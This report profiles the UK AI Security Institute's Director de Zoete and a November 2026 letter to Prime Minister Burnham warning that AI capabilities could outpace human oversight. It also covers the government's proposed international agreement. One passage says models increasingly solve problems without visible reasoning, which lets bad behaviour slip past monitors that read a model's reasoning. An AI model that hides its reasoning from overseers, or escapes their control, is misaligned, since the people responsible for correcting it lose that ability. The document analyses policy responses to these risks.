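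On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers were managing the risks, and suggested that they might even be "embedded within the AI labs". The committee's chair published the transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham was proposing principles for an international agreement. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office reported that at home he offered companies the Institute's help with evaluation and asked them to be transparent, but it announced no law on testing models. Days later his Business Secretary rejected compulsory independent tests.

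The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains the closest thing to a legal power. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a new clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham's office has said the government will pass the Bill, but presents it as a measure to protect essential services and speed up the reporting of attacks. If Smith's reading is right, ministers could reject a duty to test every model and still gain the power to inspect one when they choose.

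## De Zoete from adviser to Director, 2024 to 2026

### Seoul and Oxford

De Zoete's last big task in Downing Street was the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which Britain and South Korea hosted as a follow-up to the Bletchley summit. The Oxford Martin School calls him Britain's co-lead negotiator, or "sherpa". Sherpas agree most of a summit's text with other governments before the leaders meet.

The Seoul summit produced firmer promises than the Bletchley summit had. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish rules for deciding when the risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. But each company would set its own threshold, and no law enforced the promises. Ten countries and the European Union separately agreed to work towards a network of safety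 institutes.

De Zoete left Downing Street in July, the month Labour won the general election. His post was in the civil service, so the change of government did not automatically end it. He became a visiting fellow and senior adviser at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford.

The best guide to his views from this period is *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo of which he was a primary author. It recommended that the summits stay focused on advanced AI. There is a good practical case for this. AI affects almost every area of policy, and other international bodies already discuss its wider effects, so a summit about everything may leave little time for the dangers of the most capable models. But most countries don't build such models, and a government that mainly wants access to the technology, or worries about jobs,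 has little reason to attend a summit about the dangers of models built elsewhere.

The memo also proposed two tracks of participation, which would ease this problem by letting a host include many countries without having all of them in every negotiation. But countries outside the main negotiation would have less reason to follow whatever it produced.

Its third proposal was to link the summits, which last a day or two, to the network of safety institutes, whose staff can do technical work between summits. The network has many potential members. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, often set up with British help.

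According to a note in the memo, authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. De Zoete may therefore have disagreed with some of them, though as a primary author he presumably accepted the main ideas. The summits moved in the opposite direction from the memo's recommendations. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, India called the next one the AI Impact Summit, and both hosts gave much of the agenda to growth and public benefit.

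### Return to government

De Zoete does not seem to have held any formal post at the Institute between leaving Downing Street and becoming its Director. His UK government biography lists only one government AI job in that period, which began in March 2026 and was in the department rather than the Institute. Ilott, the Institute's founding director, became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, a former head of AI at GCHQ, replaced him at the Institute as interim director. De Zoete may have given informal advice, but the claim that he helped to found the Institute rests on his work before July 2024.

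The March job, as investment and AI adviser at DSIT, was part-time. De Zoete would try to attract investors, help British technology companies grow and represent the country at international meetings, according to Trendall. He would also have some say in AI policy. He kept his Oxford fellowship and his seat on the board of Oak National Academy, a public body of the Department for Education.

Trendall pointed out that a Labour government had hired someone who had worked closely with Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser, at the Department for Education and Vote Leave. Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had until recently been a minister, nonetheless called de Zoete "exactly what we need more of". De Zoete wrote on X that the government had "made great strides on AI and tech" and that he hoped to help make Britain "the place for tech and AI".

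Trendall's colleagues at PublicTechnology asked DSIT about de Zoete's hours, salary and grade, whether it had advertised the post, and whether it had considered anyone else. DSIT provided none of this information, but said the appointment had complied with the relevant recruitment rules. A government spokesperson called him "one of the UK's leading voices on AI". Civil service rules allow some appointments without an open competition, so DSIT's reply does not establish whether it held one.

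De Zoete's investments matter more now than they did in March, because the head of a body that tests AI companies has to worry about conflicts of interest. In the same post on X, he described himself as an "angel investor in over a hundred start-ups". This was useful experience when his job was to attract investment, and the government's spokesperson presented it that way. He did not name the start-ups. They are unlikely to include many of the giant developers whose models the Institute tests, but a start-up that builds on those models or sells safety tools could also gain or lose from the Institute's findings. Hogarth had agreed to sell such holdings when he became chair, but the government's reply in March contained no similar undertaking for de Zoete.

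He became Director in August 2026, when Beaumont returned to GCHQ. Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI* advertised a full-time post at £100,000 to £162,500 a year. If he was appointed through that advert, the appointment was more open than the one in March.

The Institute appointed Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer at about the same time. He has experience that de Zoete lacks, having worked on AI safety inside the organisation from the start. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety at the Taskforce before it became the Institute, and later led the Institute's research and evaluation teams.

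### The Institute he took over

The AI Security Institute is almost certainly now part of the Cabinet Office, although its website still places it within DSIT. Burnham broke up DSIT when he became Prime Minister in July 2026. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’ on first day* describes a plan for the Cabinet Office to house the Institute and take over AI strategy, while science and innovation would go to an enlarged business department. The Cabinet Office also announced the Institute's new vice-chair on 23 September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The move brings the Institute closer to the Prime Minister, as the Taskforce had been in 2023.

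Leung, previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser, also advises on security for a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, which is separate from the one founded in 2023. Hogarth is still chair. The research directors are Chris Summerfield, who runs an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and Pawan Mudigonda, formerly of Google DeepMind.

The Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announced the hiring of one of the Institute's strategists, describes how the Institute grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years. The Institute is distributing more than £15 million in research grants and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. This is a lot for a research body, but less than an established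 safety regulator typically costs.

The Institute's income may soon rise. The November 2026 Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how much of this the Institute would get.

### The letter to Burnham

There are few statements in de Zoete's own words since 2024. The Paris Peace Forum lists him as a speaker from his time at Oxford but doesn't quote him. As Director, he acknowledged in September that the Institute lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The most important document with his name on it is the four-page letter he and Burnikell sent to Burnham on Sunday 29 November 2026. Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of MPs the next day, and his office published the whole letter that afternoon.

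In their letter to Burnham, De Zoete and Burnikell began their argument by noting that AI companies already use AI to build their next models. They said there was evidence that this was accelerating development. If each generation of models helps researchers build the next one sooner, progress can keep speeding up. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, AI would build more capable AI without human involvement. The two men called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go and whether it would ever reach that point.

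The claim about acceleration has some outside support. Earlier in November, METR, an independent evaluator to which Anthropic had given internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

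De Zoete and Burnikell judged that current safety methods had "significant limitations", and that there was "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They did not predict that the methods would fail. Some doubt is unavoidable, because nobody can test a safety method on a model that does not exist yet. The Institute's finding that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning is a more concrete reason for doubt. Developers who watch for bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning will miss whatever the model does not write down.

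The authors concluded from these two points that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They introduced this with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", and the sentence gives no probability or date. It would be weak support for any particular law, but it carries more weight as a warning because they run an organisation that tests models before release and can see how companies develop them. They might have an interest in making their field sound urgent, but they would probably have hedged less if they had wanted to exaggerate.

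Reuters made the letter sound more alarming than it was. Its report, carried by The Straits Times, attributed to the letter a statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript Byrne published shows that Burnham said this himself, after reading the first passage. In that passage, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote about how uncertain the prospect was. The figures on cyberattacks in the same session also came from Burnham, who told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

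De Zoete and one other person signed the letter on behalf of an institution, so it does not reflect his opinions alone. But it shows what he was willing to sign three months after leaving a job that consisted largely of attracting investment. The letter gives little support to the fear that an investor would play down the risks.

### The government's response

Neither of the passages Burnham read out contained a specific request to him. He said that his intervention had come from the Institute, talks with AI companies and other leaders, but did not say what each had contributed. Much of the intervention was probably ready before the letter arrived. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis the day before the date on the letter. The letter seems to have given him public,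 expert grounds for a step he already meant to take.

Burnham put forward four principles for an international agreement:

- People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

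In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. The Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, where Britain would take over the presidency. Burnham also offered the Institute's expertise to other countries. These plans give de Zoete a larger diplomatic role than his predecessors had and resemble the Oxford memo's idea of tying summits to the institutes' technical work.

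Burnham credited Sunak with founding the Institute, which he called "a global asset". Byrne welcomed the four principles, which he thought echoed his own committee's recent report, but he asked whether the companies would go along with them, given Anthropic's redactions. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. "Even they are becoming worried", he said. That is encouraging, but a company can want governments to act and still object to a particular rule once it is written.

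The letter also attracted attention in Denmark, where Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, described its senders as the people who know most about AI safety in the world. He noted that Britain had until then regulated AI more lightly than the rest of Europe, which makes the alarm in Downing Street more striking.

Timing is one weakness of the plan. The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and if the letter is right about acceleration, AI companies could release several generations of models before then. Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) judged from Burnham's first four months in office that his timetable could change dramatically. Meanwhile, Narayan suggested on the government's behalf that people open a second bank account in case of a cyberattack.

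A harder problem is getting the necessary countries to agree. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against the loss of control, but needed the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the compact. China did not join the testing statement at Bletchley, and the White House had only recently dropped its objection to early British tests.
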